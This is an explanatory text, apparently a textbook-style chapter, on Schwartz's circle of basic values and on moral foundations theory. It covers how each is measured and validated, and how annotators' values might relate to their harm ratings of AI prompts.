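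| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is often in contact with | Helpful, honest | All three |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Equality, social justice | Organism, group |

The three requirements make it plausible that these goals would appear everywhere, but they don't yield exactly ten values. That number also depends on Schwartz's data. He says that he keeps tradition and conformity separate because of empirical findings. He also considered an eleventh value, spirituality, which would cover goals such as finding meaning in life. He doubted that it followed from the three requirements, and he rejected it after it appeared as a distinct group in only 42% of the 97 samples he had collected by 1994.

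### Why the values form a circle

Acts that serve one value often obstruct another. Someone who works every weekend to win a promotion has less time to help a friend move house, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. The promotion also brings authority over other people, so achievement is compatible with power. Similarly, people who seek novelty tend to neglect old customs, while those who keep the customs find it natural to obey parents and teachers.

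According to Schwartz, neighbouring values share a motive, and the shared motive changes with each step round the circle:

- Self-direction and stimulation share an interest in novelty and mastery.
- Stimulation and hedonism share a desire for pleasant arousal.
- Hedonism and achievement both aim at satisfaction for oneself.
- Achievement and power both aim at social superiority and esteem.
- Power and security both respond to uncertainty, by controlling relationships and resources.
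- Security and conformity both protect order and harmony between people.
- Conformity and benevolence both call for behaviour that supports close relationships.
- Benevolence and universalism both put other people's good above selfish interests.
- Universalism and self-direction both involve relying on one's own judgment and being comfortable with diversity.

The last step leads back to self-direction. Tradition is missing from the list because it shares a wedge with conformity. Both mean subordinating oneself to others' expectations, but conformity concerns people one deals with often, such as a parent or boss, while tradition concerns customs handed down from the past. Schwartz places tradition further from the centre because it conflicts more strongly with the opposing values.

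The order has to come from how people's questionnaire ratings of the values correlate. These shared motives can't establish it by themselves, since it is easy to think of motives shared by values that are not neighbours. For instance, wanting one's family to be safe seems to belong to benevolence as much as to security.

Schwartz summarises the circle with two axes. One sets self-enhancement (power and achievement), which means pursuing one's own interests, against self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence), which means caring about other people's. The other sets openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) against conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, note that it lies closer to openness in about two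 thirds of samples.

A person can hold opposed values and act on both at different times, since the conflict arises within a single act. For example, an ambitious surgeon may well be a devoted friend on her days off.

### The prediction that makes the circle useful

If the order is right, the values' correlations with any other variable should follow it. Suppose an attitude correlates most positively with one value and most negatively with another. Its correlations with the other eight should fall steadily from the high point to the low point in both directions around the circle. A researcher who has reason to expect a particular high and low point can therefore predict the pattern across all ten values.

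Schwartz applies this reasoning to the European Social Survey of 2002–3, in which more than 35,000 people completed a values questionnaire and said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. He expected the strongest opposition from people who prize conformity and tradition. Both values favour following established rules, and he argued that these people would feel threatened by any departure from heterosexual family life, which has been the foundation of nearly every society. Agreement correlated negatively with both values and positively with hedonism and universalism. Schwartz finds the positive correlations plausible because hedonism is about personal pleasure and universalism includes tolerance.

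The circular order connects these four correlations, which would otherwise each need a separate explanation. If support for gay people's freedom correlates most positively with universalism, the correlations should fall through benevolence to tradition in one direction, and through self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power and security to conformity in the other. Self-direction and stimulation would then have to correlate with support at least as positively as hedonism does. A dip between universalism and hedonism would count against the theory, even though someone could surely think of a reason for it afterwards.

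A smaller study shows what such a series looks like in numbers. Sagiv and Schwartz measured how ready 151 Jewish schoolteachers in Israel were for social contact with Israeli Arabs. They expected the highest correlation for universalism and the lowest for tradition, because contact exposes people to customs that differ from their own. Going one way from universalism, the correlations were:

| Universalism | Self-direction | Stimulation | Hedonism | Achievement | Power | Security | Tradition |
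|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.05 | −0.31 | −0.41 |

In the other direction, they fell from 0.40 to 0.13 for benevolence, then to −0.19 for conformity and −0.41 for tradition. The only exception was a slight rise for achievement.

The fit depends on where tradition goes. Tradition shares a wedge with conformity, so Schwartz can list it next to security, as he does here, or next to benevolence, as he does in *Basic Human Values*. With the second order, the series would rise from −0.31 for security to −0.19 for conformity and then fall to −0.41 for tradition, which adds another exception. Having one ambiguous position out of ten makes the prediction somewhat easier to satisfy, but doesn't make it empty.

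The prediction also concerns only the order of the correlations, not their size. GESIS, a German social science institute, reports how values correlated with willingness to accept immigrants among over 54,000 respondents to a later round of the European Social Survey. As expected, the correlation was highest for universalism and lowest for security, and only stimulation was out of order. Yet these two correlations were 0.11 and −0.12, so security alone explained about 1.4% of the variance. The correlations can therefore follow the predicted order almost perfectly even when values are a very weak predictor of what a particular person thinks.

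### From ten values to nineteen

Schwartz always regarded the borders between the values as somewhat arbitrary. The circle is a continuum of motives, like a colour wheel, and one can divide it into more or fewer values. In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues divided it into 19 and tested this version on 6,059 people in ten countries.

| Original value | Values in the 2012 version |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Freedom of thought; freedom of action |
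| Stimulation, hedonism, achievement | Not split |
| Power | Dominance over people; control of resources; face (protecting one's public image and avoiding humiliation) |
| Security | Personal; societal |
| Conformity | Following rules; not upsetting or harming other people (interpersonal conformity) |
| Tradition | Tradition |
| (between conformity and benevolence) | Humility |
| Benevolence | Caring; dependability |
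| Universalism | Concern for equality and justice; protecting nature; tolerance |

Face lies on the border between power and security. Questions about tradition had also measured humility, which was not part of its definition. Researchers can still merge neighbouring values to recover the original ten or the four groups at the ends of the axes.

The finer version is useful when two parts of a value relate differently to an attitude. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany, people who cared about societal security tended to think that immigration has bad consequences. Caring about personal security made no difference. A researcher with a single score for security might have concluded that these people feared for their own safety, when they were worried about the stability of their society.

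### Where harm sits on the circle

At least four of the ten values involve concern about harming people, though none is called harm. These values differ in whose harm matters and why.

Conformity is the only one of the ten values whose definition mentions harming others. But Schwartz thinks that people who act from conformity cooperate to avoid bad consequences for themselves, whereas benevolent people have internalized a concern for others. For example, two colleagues might both refrain from mocking a third, one to avoid hurting him and the other to avoid the office's disapproval. They would rate the mockery as equally harmful while the office disapproved of it, but their ratings would differ if the whole office started laughing.

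Benevolence covers harm to family, friends and other people one is close to, and universalism extends this concern to strangers and nature. Security covers threats to safety and social order, including threats to the person judging.

The 2012 version doesn't solve the problem. Of its 19 definitions, only the one for interpersonal conformity mentions harming other people. A researcher who searched the list for "harm" would therefore pick a value whose main motive, according to Schwartz and colleagues, is to avoid negative reactions from others.

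Universalism, benevolence, conformity and security, together with tradition, take up half the circle, and the two at the ends, universalism and security, can be linked to opposite views, as they were on immigration. This can mislead a researcher who correlates values with harm ratings. Suppose that ratings of insults against immigrants correlate at 0.2 with universalism and −0.2 with security, and that ratings of insults against the police show the reverse (these numbers are invented). If the ratings of both kinds of insult are equally spread out, a person's average rating across the two will correlate at zero with both values. A researcher who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that values have nothing to do with harm judgments.

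It would be safer to analyse different kinds of harm separately, and to state in advance where on the circle each one's association with values should peak. Regressions that include all ten values also need care, because neighbouring values overlap and their coefficients can be unstable.

The theory is also purely descriptive. If annotators who value security judge a request harmless, we learn something about them but not whether they are right.

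### The parent's request

The parent's request to read a daughter's messages in secret sets security against self-direction, which are on opposite sides of the circle. Reading the messages may keep the girl safe, but it takes away some of her freedom to run her own friendships. (These placements are illustrative and not the output of a real system.) One could therefore predict that harm ratings of the request will correlate most positively with annotators' self-direction and most negatively with their security. The correlations should then be fairly high for universalism and stimulation, and fairly low for power and conformity.

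This prediction assumes that people who value self-direction for themselves also value it for others. Self-direction, in Schwartz's sense, is about the freedom to determine one's own actions, so Nadia could prize her own independence and still think that parents should keep an eye on their children. The survey on gay people's freedom gives some reason to think that people extend such values to others, since those who cared more about their own pleasure were also more likely to support other people's freedom. It is less clear whether they would do the same for a fifteen-year-old, because many adults who want freedom for other adults don't want it for children.

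The other considerations are harder to classify. Tom wants to protect the girl, which could be security or benevolence. Nadia objects to the deception, and honesty is one of Schwartz's examples of benevolence, so the same value may raise her rating and lower his. Irene is concerned about a woman whose boyfriend might use the instructions. This concern for a stranger fits universalism best, but labelling it "security" would group her with Tom, although their ratings are far apart.

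Privacy is not among the 56 values in the survey Schwartz used in 1994. Anyone who labels the request has to decide whether to treat privacy as a kind of independence, which lies across the circle from the parent's worry, or as a kind of safety, which belongs to the same value as the worry.

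## How value priorities are measured and whether the circle holds

Schwartz's circle is a claim about how people's answers to questions correlate, so the evidence for it depends on the questions. Researchers can choose from several questionnaires, which don't all produce the same result.

### The questionnaires

The oldest measure of these values is the Schwartz Value Survey, which lists abstract values such as equality and wealth, each with a short explanation. People rate each one as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). They first pick their most and least important values and use them as fixed points for rating the rest. The task assumes that people have already put their values into words. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) acknowledge that the survey worked less well with adolescents and people with less education.

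The Portrait Values Questionnaire describes people in a sentence or two, without mentioning values, and asks how much each of them is like the respondent. One portrait is of a woman who thinks it important never to annoy anyone. Someone who finds this woman very much like herself scores high on conformity. The questionnaire deliberately has respondents compare the woman with themselves, because they know only one thing about her and so compare her on that. If they had to compare themselves with her, they might start thinking about parts of their self-image that have nothing to do with values.

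The portrait is about annoying people, not harming them, so somebody could score high on conformity and still not care much about serious harm.

In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) compares the survey with three versions of the portraits. The last row of the table gives the share of samples in which the items for each of the ten values occupied a separate region on a map of all the items.

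| | Value Survey | Portraits, 21 items | Portraits, 40 items | Portraits, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 57 | 21 | 40 | 57 |
| Minutes needed | 10–20 | 2–5 | 4–8 | 4–8 |
| Average alpha for the ten values | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Samples that separate all ten | 30% | 79% | 44% | 80% |

These results don't allow a fair comparison of the 21-item and 40-item versions, because large samples and samples from richer countries tend to separate the values better. The 21-item version seems to do far better despite its lower reliability, but its samples came from the European Social Survey and had over 1,000 people each, while most of the others had between 150 and 300.

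The 21-item version also does worse in confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether two values correlate too highly to be treated as separate. Schwartz and Cieciuch report that the 21 items distinguish only seven values by this test. Beierlein, Davidov and colleagues (2012), in *Testing the discriminant validity of Schwartz’ Portrait Value Questionnaire items*, likewise describe three pairs of values that correlate too highly in some of the instruments.

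The European Social Survey used the 21 items for eleven rounds and replaced them in the twelfth (2025–26) with 20 shorter ones. In *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) warn that researchers can't compare the old and new scores directly. They expect the ranking of values to stay largely the same, but had no data yet to check this. In trial interviews, Ukrainian refugees asked whether to answer as they were before the war or as they were now, so the revised instructions include the word "now".

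### One item for a whole value

Lindeman and Verkasalo's Short Schwartz's Value Survey (2005) has only ten items, one for each value, which makes it attractive for questionnaires that also measure many other things. Coșa and Trifan (2026), in *Parental Values and Children's Resilience*, gave it to 245 Romanian parents, and Li and colleagues gave it to people who rated AI prompts for harm. It is still less common than the full survey. Of the 34 articles on Schwartz's values in the scoping review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, 15 used the full survey and three used the short one.

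Cronbach's alpha needs several items, so it can't be calculated for a value measured by only one. Researchers can instead give people the survey twice and compare the answers, or pool neighbouring values. *Who Panics When They Think of Work?* reports alphas between 0.74 and 0.84 after pooling the ten items into four groups. These alphas are respectable, but they apply to the groups rather than the ten values.

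A rough calculation shows how much using a single item can weaken a correlation. The revised portraits use three items for each of the 19 narrower values, with an average alpha of 0.72. If the three are equally good, one of them alone has a reliability of about 0.46. Suppose that annotators' security values really correlate at −0.30 (an invented figure) with their harm ratings of the parent's request. Random error in the single answer multiplies the correlation by the square root of 0.46, which reduces it to −0.20 and the explained variance from 0.09 to 0.04. A weak result from the short survey may therefore be partly due to this error.

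The single item also merges concepts that may need to be measured separately, such as personal and societal security, which related differently to views on immigration.

### Why researchers centre the ratings

*Who Panics When They Think of Work?* reports an alpha of 0.84 for all ten items together, which would require an average correlation of about 0.34 if the items have equal variances. Apparently people who rate one value highly tend to rate most of the others highly too, even though some of these values are supposed to conflict.

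People who rate every value highly may care more about all of them, or they may just tend to choose high numbers. Researchers usually can't tell which, so they subtract each person's average rating from each of that person's ratings. *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders* gives two reasons for doing this. It removes differences in how people use the scale, and it leaves the relative importance of each value, which is what the theory is about.

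Here is an example with invented ratings on a scale from 0 to 8. Tom's ratings average 5 and Nadia's average 7.

| Value | Tom's rating | Tom, centred | Nadia's rating | Nadia, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 5 | 0 | 8 | +1 |
| Stimulation | 3 | −2 | 7 | 0 |
| Hedonism | 3 | −2 | 7 | 0 |
| Achievement | 4 | −1 | 6 | −1 |
| Power | 3 | −2 | 5 | −2 |
| Security | 8 | +3 | 7 | 0 |
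| Conformity | 6 | +1 | 7 | 0 |
| Tradition | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 |
| Benevolence | 8 | +3 | 8 | +1 |
| Universalism | 6 | +1 | 8 | +1 |

Nadia rates conformity 7 and Tom rates it 6, but conformity is more important to Tom than most of his other values, while for Nadia it is only average. A researcher who used the raw ratings would wrongly conclude that conformity is a higher priority for Nadia than for Tom.

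The simplest way to place someone on the two axes is to subtract the average for one end from the average for the other. Tom's openness to change averages (0 − 2)/2 = −1 and his conservation averages (3 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1, so he is at −2 on that axis. His self-transcendence averages 2 and his self-enhancement −1.5, so he is at +3.5 on the other axis. Nadia is at +0.5 and +2.5. The calculation leaves out hedonism because it belongs partly to two ends. The raw ratings would give the same positions, because the subtraction cancels out a person's average. Centring matters only when researchers look at the values one at a time.

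Researchers using the longer questionnaires must also decide whether to adjust for each person's average rating. *The effect of self-focus on personal and social foraging behaviour*, for instance, subtracted each person's average over all 56 survey items before combining the items into ten values.

Centring has a price. Tom's ten centred scores add up to zero, and so do everyone else's, so the tenth score follows from the other nine. A regression can't then give each value a coefficient of its own. Suppose a model predicts

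harm rating = 50 + 4 × self-direction − 4 × security.

The model predicts 38 for Tom and 54 for Nadia. Adding 4 to all ten coefficients gives self-direction 8, security 0 and the other eight values 4 each. The predictions are still 38 and 54, because the change adds 4 times the sum of each person's ten scores, which is 0. In the first version security lowers the rating and hedonism has no effect, while in the second security has no effect and hedonism raises the rating. Both versions fit the data equally well, so the data can't show which is correct.

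If a researcher drops one value to get a unique answer, each remaining coefficient describes its value relative to the dropped one. With the longer questionnaires, the value scores may add up to only roughly zero, because the values have different numbers of items. The software will then produce all ten coefficients without an error message, but they will be very unstable.

Centring also creates negative correlations. If ten ratings have equal variances and are uncorrelated, each pair will correlate at −1/9, or about −0.11, after centring. A small negative correlation between two centred values is therefore not evidence that they conflict.

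### What a circle means mathematically

In 1954 Louis Guttman used the term circumplex for a pattern in which a variable's correlations with the others fall with distance around a circle as far as the opposite side, then rise again. He distinguished the circulant, in which the variables are equally spaced and all neighbours therefore correlate equally, from the quasi-circumplex, which allows unequal gaps. Schwartz never claimed that his values were equally spaced, so his theory should be tested against the quasi-circumplex.

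Michael Browne later turned this into a function that researchers can fit to data. The correlation between two values depends on the angle θ between them:

$$r(\theta) = b_0 + b_1\cos\theta + b_2\cos 2\theta + \dots$$

The weights *b* are zero or positive, and they add up to 1 so that a value correlates perfectly with itself. This invented example uses *b*₀ = 0.4 and *b*₁ = 0.6 and places four values on the circle. In the middle column they are 90 degrees apart. In the right-hand column self-direction has moved 30 degrees towards universalism.

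| Pair | Equal spacing | Self-direction moved |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism and self-direction | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Self-direction and power | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Power and security | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Security and universalism | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Universalism and power | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Self-direction and security | −0.20 | −0.12 |

Both columns fit the quasi-circumplex, but only the middle one is a circulant. These are correlations between error-free scores. Real answers contain error, so observed correlations will be closer to zero.

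With real data, a program estimates the angles and weights that best reproduce the 45 correlations among the ten values. Researchers often report the misfit as the RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation), where 0 is the best possible result and anything below 0.06 is usually acceptable.

A good fit alone doesn't confirm Schwartz's theory, because the program can place the values in any order around the circle. If it places power between universalism and benevolence, the theory is wrong even if the RMSEA is excellent. The formula can also describe a circle when opposed values correlate positively. With *b*₀ = 0.81 and *b*₁ = 0.19, for example, values on opposite sides correlate at 0.62.

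### The 2012 meta-analysis

*Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values* (Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle, 2012) is the largest test of this kind. Only 42 of the 392 suitable studies had printed the correlations, so the researchers requested them for most of the rest. They obtained 318 correlation matrices from 88 studies and the European Social Survey, covering 251,239 people in 65 countries. About three quarters of the matrices came from the portraits and the rest from the Schwartz Value Survey.

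The matrices differed too much to be averaged, so Steinmetz and colleagues grouped those with similar correlations into eight clusters and fitted Browne's function to each cluster. Each cluster in the table is named after its most common kind of sample, though most clusters contain other kinds too. The last column gives the estimated correlation between opposite points on the circle, with measurement error removed.

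| Cluster | People | Using portraits | RMSEA | Order of values | Opposite points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin European and Latin American students | 18,615 | 85% | 0.046 | Very good | −0.11 |
| German-speaking and Nordic, European Social Survey | 86,337 | 100% | 0.057 | Good | −0.20 |
| Latin European and English-speaking, mixed ages | 17,077 | 75% | 0.000 | Good | 0.04 |
| Nordic students | 11,152 | 58% | Not available | Good | −1.00 |
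| European, other surveys | 19,399 | 79% | 0.094 | Good | −0.03 |
| English-speaking and Latin American | 4,743 | 40% | 0.038 | Bad | 0.62 |
| Eastern European, European Social Survey | 74,136 | 100% | 0.080 | Very bad | 0.11 |
| No clear profile | 20,220 | 53% | 0.092 | Very bad | 0.32 |

The first three clusters, which contained a little under half of the people, fit well and had roughly the right order. But tradition and conformity were too far apart in the first cluster, and self-direction fell between hedonism and stimulation in the other two. Steinmetz and colleagues give little weight to the misplaced self-direction, because the three values were so close together that their order was uncertain.

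Good model fit alone doesn't show that the circle holds. In the English-speaking and Latin American cluster, the RMSEA is good, but all ten values fall in one half of the circle and some are in the wrong order. Steinmetz and colleagues suspect a general factor, possibly a habit of giving high or low ratings to everything. They also note that this cluster relied most on the Schwartz Value Survey.

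In the last two clusters, the values form two groups rather than a circle, with openness and self-enhancement on one side and conservation and self-transcendence on the other. The questionnaire alone can't explain this, since the Eastern European samples used the same portraits as the German-speaking and Nordic ones. Region alone can't explain it either, because other Eastern European samples fell in a cluster with nearly the predicted order.

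Part of the prediction about the parent's request is that people who value universalism will give it higher harm ratings. The difference would reverse this, because in a sample where the values form only two groups, universalism is grouped with security and so should go with lower ratings.

Steinmetz and colleagues did not code whether the original studies had centred their scores. That could account for some of the differences between the clusters, since centring lowers correlations. The matrices within each cluster also still varied quite a lot, except in the two clusters dominated by the European Social Survey. A researcher can't predict from this after-the-fact sorting which cluster a new sample will belong to. This is a particular problem outside Europe and the Americas. Only eight matrices came from sub-Saharan Africa, and seven fell into the cluster with no clear profile. Someone whose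 annotators live in Uganda would have to check that the circle holds for them before relying on it.

Schwartz and Klaus Boehnke had reached a more favourable verdict in 2004, using confirmatory factor analysis with constraints that forced the values into a quasi-circumplex. But they used only the Schwartz Value Survey and, as Steinmetz and colleagues object, pooled 46 samples into one analysis. Pooling can hide deviations from the circle in individual samples. If self-direction is too close to hedonism in half of the samples and too far away in the other half, its average position will be right.

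### Maps that favour circles

Most of the evidence for the circle comes from multidimensional scaling, which places highly correlated items close together on a map. Researchers then draw borders between the values and judge by eye whether the regions follow the predicted order. Steinmetz and colleagues report that Hubert, Arabie and Meulman showed in 1998 that the technique is biased towards circular arrangements.

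No more than three points can all be equally far apart on a flat map, so a program that has to place ten equally dissimilar values on one will tend to spread them around a ring. A ring is therefore weak evidence for Schwartz's theory.

The order of the values is much better evidence. Ten values can be arranged around a circle in 181,440 different ways, even if rotations and mirror images count as the same. An artefact that produces rings would not explain why power falls next to achievement and opposite universalism. The main worry is that researchers who draw the borders between values themselves already know where the values are supposed to go.

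The largest test of the 19-value version still relies on these maps. Schwartz and Cieciuch analysed responses to the revised portraits from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, and report that the map across groups reproduced the predicted order of all 19 values perfectly. Fifteen values were reliable in the vast majority of groups and two more in most. Factor analysis also supported the distinctions between almost all neighbouring values, but Schwartz and Cieciuch ran it separately for each of the four broad groups of values, so it didn't test the circle as a whole. They judged the circle in a single country by comparing its map with a map based on all the groups together, so a country could do well by resembling the average.

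Almost all the values reached metric invariance. Schwartz and Cieciuch did not expect scalar invariance, so comparisons of countries' average scores may still be biased.

More recent studies have mostly used the same approach. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested the revised portraits on 9,590 people aged 11 to 60 and found that the portraits measured all 19 values consistently. They also examined the circle with multidimensional scaling. In *Value-related educational goals of primary school teachers*, the ten values formed the expected circle in Swiss and British data from the European Social Survey. The circle remained when the researchers also placed respondents on the map near the values they preferred. This is reassuring, though one would most expect to find the circle in Western European samples.

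### From values to behaviour

In *Values and Behavior* (2003), Anat Bardi and Schwartz tested whether values relate to behavior, since even a perfect measure of values might predict little of what people do. They compared people's values with how often they did things that express those values, as reported by themselves or by people who knew them. The link was strong for stimulation and tradition, moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence.

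Security, conformity and benevolence are among the values most directly relevant to harm, so their weak correlation with behaviour is a problem for anyone studying it. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms obscure the connection. Most people are under pressure to be helpful and polite whatever they value, which leaves less variation in behaviour for values to explain.

Suppose that 5 people out of 100 secretly read a friend's messages, and all five come from the half of the group that values benevolence less. Even with a pattern this clear, the correlation between valuing benevolence and leaving the messages alone is only 0.23, which explains about 5% of the variance.

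Values can predict behavior better when norms leave people a real choice. In the Israeli experiment on dividing money, people who rated benevolence high and power low cooperated about twice as often as everyone else. If the four value groups were equally large, this difference amounts to a correlation of roughly 0.4, though the figure is uncertain and depends on combining two values.

Harm ratings may be closer to the experiment than to the snooping example. An annotator who rates the parent's request won't offend a friend or lose anything by answering 15 rather than 72. But the annotator is also not deciding whether to read somebody's messages, and people may judge a parent by standards that they don't apply at home.

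Even a strong correlation between values and harm judgments wouldn't show that the values shape the judgments. Schwartz argues that people adapt their values to their circumstances, usually by giving more importance to what they can attain. People whose jobs allow them freedom of choice, for example, come to value self-direction more and conformity less. But people value security more when they lack it. A father who has just learned that a stranger is writing to his daughter may rate security higher than he did a month ago. If he also judges the parent's request harmless, his fright could explain both answers.

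## Moral foundations theory

Schwartz's list has no single place for harm, and it includes goals such as pleasure that have little to do with morality. Moral foundations theory is only about morality, and it treats concern about harm as one of several separate moral concerns. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed the theory in 2004, using an analogy with taste. Human tongues have receptors for only five tastes, and every cuisine in the world has to please them, however different the cuisines are. Haidt and Joseph looked for concerns that could play the same part in the world's moral codes. They settled on five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. (Haidt and his colleagues sometimes write "sanctity" for purity.)

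### The four claims

In *Moral Foundations Theory* (2013), Graham, Haidt and colleagues reduce the theory to four claims: nativism, cultural learning, intuitionism and pluralism. They say they would have to abandon the theory if any of these proved false.

Nativism is the view that morality is partly innate. Graham and colleagues use "innate" to mean that genes organise the moral mind before experience, and experience then revises it. They illustrate this with an experiment on young rhesus monkeys that had shown no fear of snakes. After watching a video of an adult monkey frightened by a plastic snake, the young monkeys feared the plastic snake too, but a video of an adult frightened by plastic flowers did not make them fear the flowers. The monkeys had to learn to fear snakes, but they were prepared to learn it. Graham and colleagues think that children are similarly prepared to learn revenge,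 and much less prepared to learn to love their enemies.

Cultural learning revises people's innate moral dispositions. A girl in a traditional Hindu household bows to elders, guests and gods throughout her childhood, and as an adult she starts to bow automatically when she meets a respected politician. An American girl from a secular home may grow up without this reflex, although both girls began with the same readiness to notice rank.

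According to the intuitionist claim, moral judgments usually begin as quick feelings that something is good or bad, and people reason mostly afterwards, to defend their judgments to others. If so, this is one reason annotators often can't explain their ratings accurately. Later in the chapter, Graham and colleagues discuss an objection from the developmental psychologist Darcia Narvaez, who thinks that either intuition or reasoning can come first, and that expert intuitions often begin as deliberate thought. Her account seems to fit an annotator who has spent weeks applying a written policy better than it fits someone reacting instantly to a headline.

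Pluralism is the claim that there are several moral foundations because our ancestors faced several recurring social problems, and there is no reason to expect that one mechanism evolved to solve them all. Graham and colleagues don't claim to know how many there are, only that there is more than one.

### The foundations and the problems behind them

The table gives the adaptive problem that Graham and colleagues propose for each of the original five foundations, with an example of a violation.

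| Foundation | Adaptive problem | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting and caring for children | A babysitter ignores a crying toddler |
| Fairness | Gaining from two-way partnerships | A flatmate borrows money and never pays it back |
| Loyalty | Forming coalitions that hold together | A player sells the team's tactics to its rival |
| Authority | Forging useful relationships within a hierarchy | A pupil mocks a teacher in front of the class |
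| Purity | Avoiding communicable diseases | A son eats meat in the ten days after his father's death |

The last example comes from research among Brahmins in India, for whom the meal breaks rules about "death pollution". Most people in Western countries would see nothing wrong with it.

A foundation can respond to things far removed from the problem it evolved to solve. Parents' sensitivity to their own children's distress now extends to baby seals and cartoon characters. Disgust, which protects people from disease, can also make them condemn immigrants or unusual sexual practices. The psychologist John Jost worried that calling loyalty, authority and purity "moral" might legitimise prejudice and blind obedience. Graham and colleagues reply that the theory only describes morality, but they concede that some of their earlier writing did not clearly distinguish describing from justifying.

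Jost also proposed adding liberty to the list. Its violation is oppression, and a husband who decides which friends his wife may see would be an example. In 2007 Haidt and his colleagues offered $1,000 to anyone who could show that a foundation was missing or that the list should be shorter. Nobody won the full prize, but Jost received $500 for his proposal, and two other entrants received the same amount for proposing waste and ownership. Haidt has since argued for liberty as a sixth foundation, though the 2013 chapter still treats it as a candidate and names an adaptive problem only for the original five.

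The other change is to fairness, which *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) divides into equality and proportionality. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and describes the people psychologists usually study.) Suppose three friends earn $900 for painting a house, and one of them works six hours while the others work three hours each. Equality would give each friend $300. Proportionality would give $450 to the one who worked longest and $225 to each of the others, so no division satisfies both principles.

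Atari and colleagues base the split between equality and proportionality on earlier research about justice and on questionnaire answers, rather than on two separate adaptive problems. The answers support the split. Across 19 countries, equality and proportionality scores had an average correlation of only 0.21, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. Someone who cares a lot about equality may care a lot or very little about proportionality, and vice versa.

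### Wrong without being harmful

If care is only one foundation, people can condemn an act without thinking that it hurts anybody. Suppose a man asks an AI assistant for an obscene song about his late grandfather, to sing alone at the grave. An annotator may find this disgusting and disrespectful and still be unable to name a victim. (Some psychologists think that she perceives harm all the same, perhaps to the grandfather.)

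This creates a problem for anyone who collects harm ratings. If the annotator takes the question literally, she will rate the song near 0. If she uses the scale to show how much she disapproves, she might give it 60. A researcher who sees only the 60 can't tell whether she thinks anyone gets hurt. It would help to ask separately how harmful the request is and how wrong it is.

The difference between harm and purity also affects how much intent matters. In an experiment by Young and Saxe, people judged accidental and intentional cases of assault and incest. Intent was central to their judgments of assault but much less important for incest. A policy that excuses honest mistakes might therefore seem right to annotators for injuries but wrong for purity violations.

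Care can count for or against the parent's request to read a daughter's messages. It lowers Tom's rating because he worries about the girl, and raises Irene's because she worries about a stalker's victim. Nadia's objection to the secrecy fits fairness, because Graham and colleagues count deception among its original triggers. Tom could also appeal to a parent's authority, the girl's friends could complain of disloyalty, and liberty would cover the girl's wish to run her own life. These labels are illustrative, not the output of a real system. Privacy is neither a moral foundation nor one of Schwartz's ten values.

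Annotators' care scores would therefore probably predict their ratings of this request poorly, even though care is the foundation concerned with harm. Authority scores might predict them better, since authority mostly favours the parent.

### The questionnaires

Most of the evidence for the theory comes from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), which Graham and colleagues published in 2011. It has 30 items, six for each foundation. In half of them, people rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong, such as whether some people were treated differently from others (a fairness item). In the other half, they agree or disagree with moral statements. One purity statement is that people shouldn't do disgusting things even if no one is harmed, a kind of judgment that the theory allows for. A 20-item short form keeps four items per foundation, two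 in each format.

According to the theory, the foundations produce rapid intuitions, but the questionnaire records opinions that people have had time to consider. In 2010 Graham compared people's intuitions with their stated opinions, using measures such as reactions to words flashed for a fraction of a second. Liberals responded more strongly to loyalty, authority and purity than their stated opinions suggested, while conservatives showed no such discrepancy. A low purity score may therefore mean that someone lacks intuitions about purity, or that they have them but reject them.

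Atari and colleagues wrote a new questionnaire, the MFQ-2, to measure six foundations: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. They started with 116 statements and reduced them to 50 over several rounds, using answers from the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. They dropped the relevance format, which had made scores less consistent. People now rate how well each statement describes them on a scale from 1 to 5.

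The main test covered 3,902 people in 19 other countries, with about 205 in each. Atari and colleagues used their answers to drop another 14 statements, leaving the final 36. A further 1,410 people, 82% of them American, completed both the old and the new questionnaires along with other psychological scales. Across 30 outcomes, including empathy, religiosity and political orientation, the MFQ-2 explained an average of 37% of the variance, compared with 30% for the original. These outcomes were also measured by questionnaire, so the results don't show how well either version predicts behaviour or ratings of a text.

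### Liberals and conservatives

The theory's best-known finding, reported by Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek in 2009, is that American liberals valued care and fairness more than conservatives did, while conservatives put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers found this pattern with four methods. Participants rated how morally relevant various concerns were, judged moral statements, and said how much money they would need to break a taboo. The researchers also counted words related to the foundations in sermons from liberal and conservative churches.

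The table shows each foundation's correlation with conservatism in a larger study from 2011. A negative number means that liberals scored higher.

| Foundation | United States (80,322 people) | Average of 12 world regions |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.35 | −0.20 |
| Fairness | −0.44 | −0.32 |
| Loyalty | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Authority | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Purity | 0.58 | 0.49 |

The direction was the same in every region, but more than 80% of the participants were American, and only 153 were from Africa. All of them had chosen to visit a research website and answered in English. They are probably more interested in moral questions than most people in their countries.

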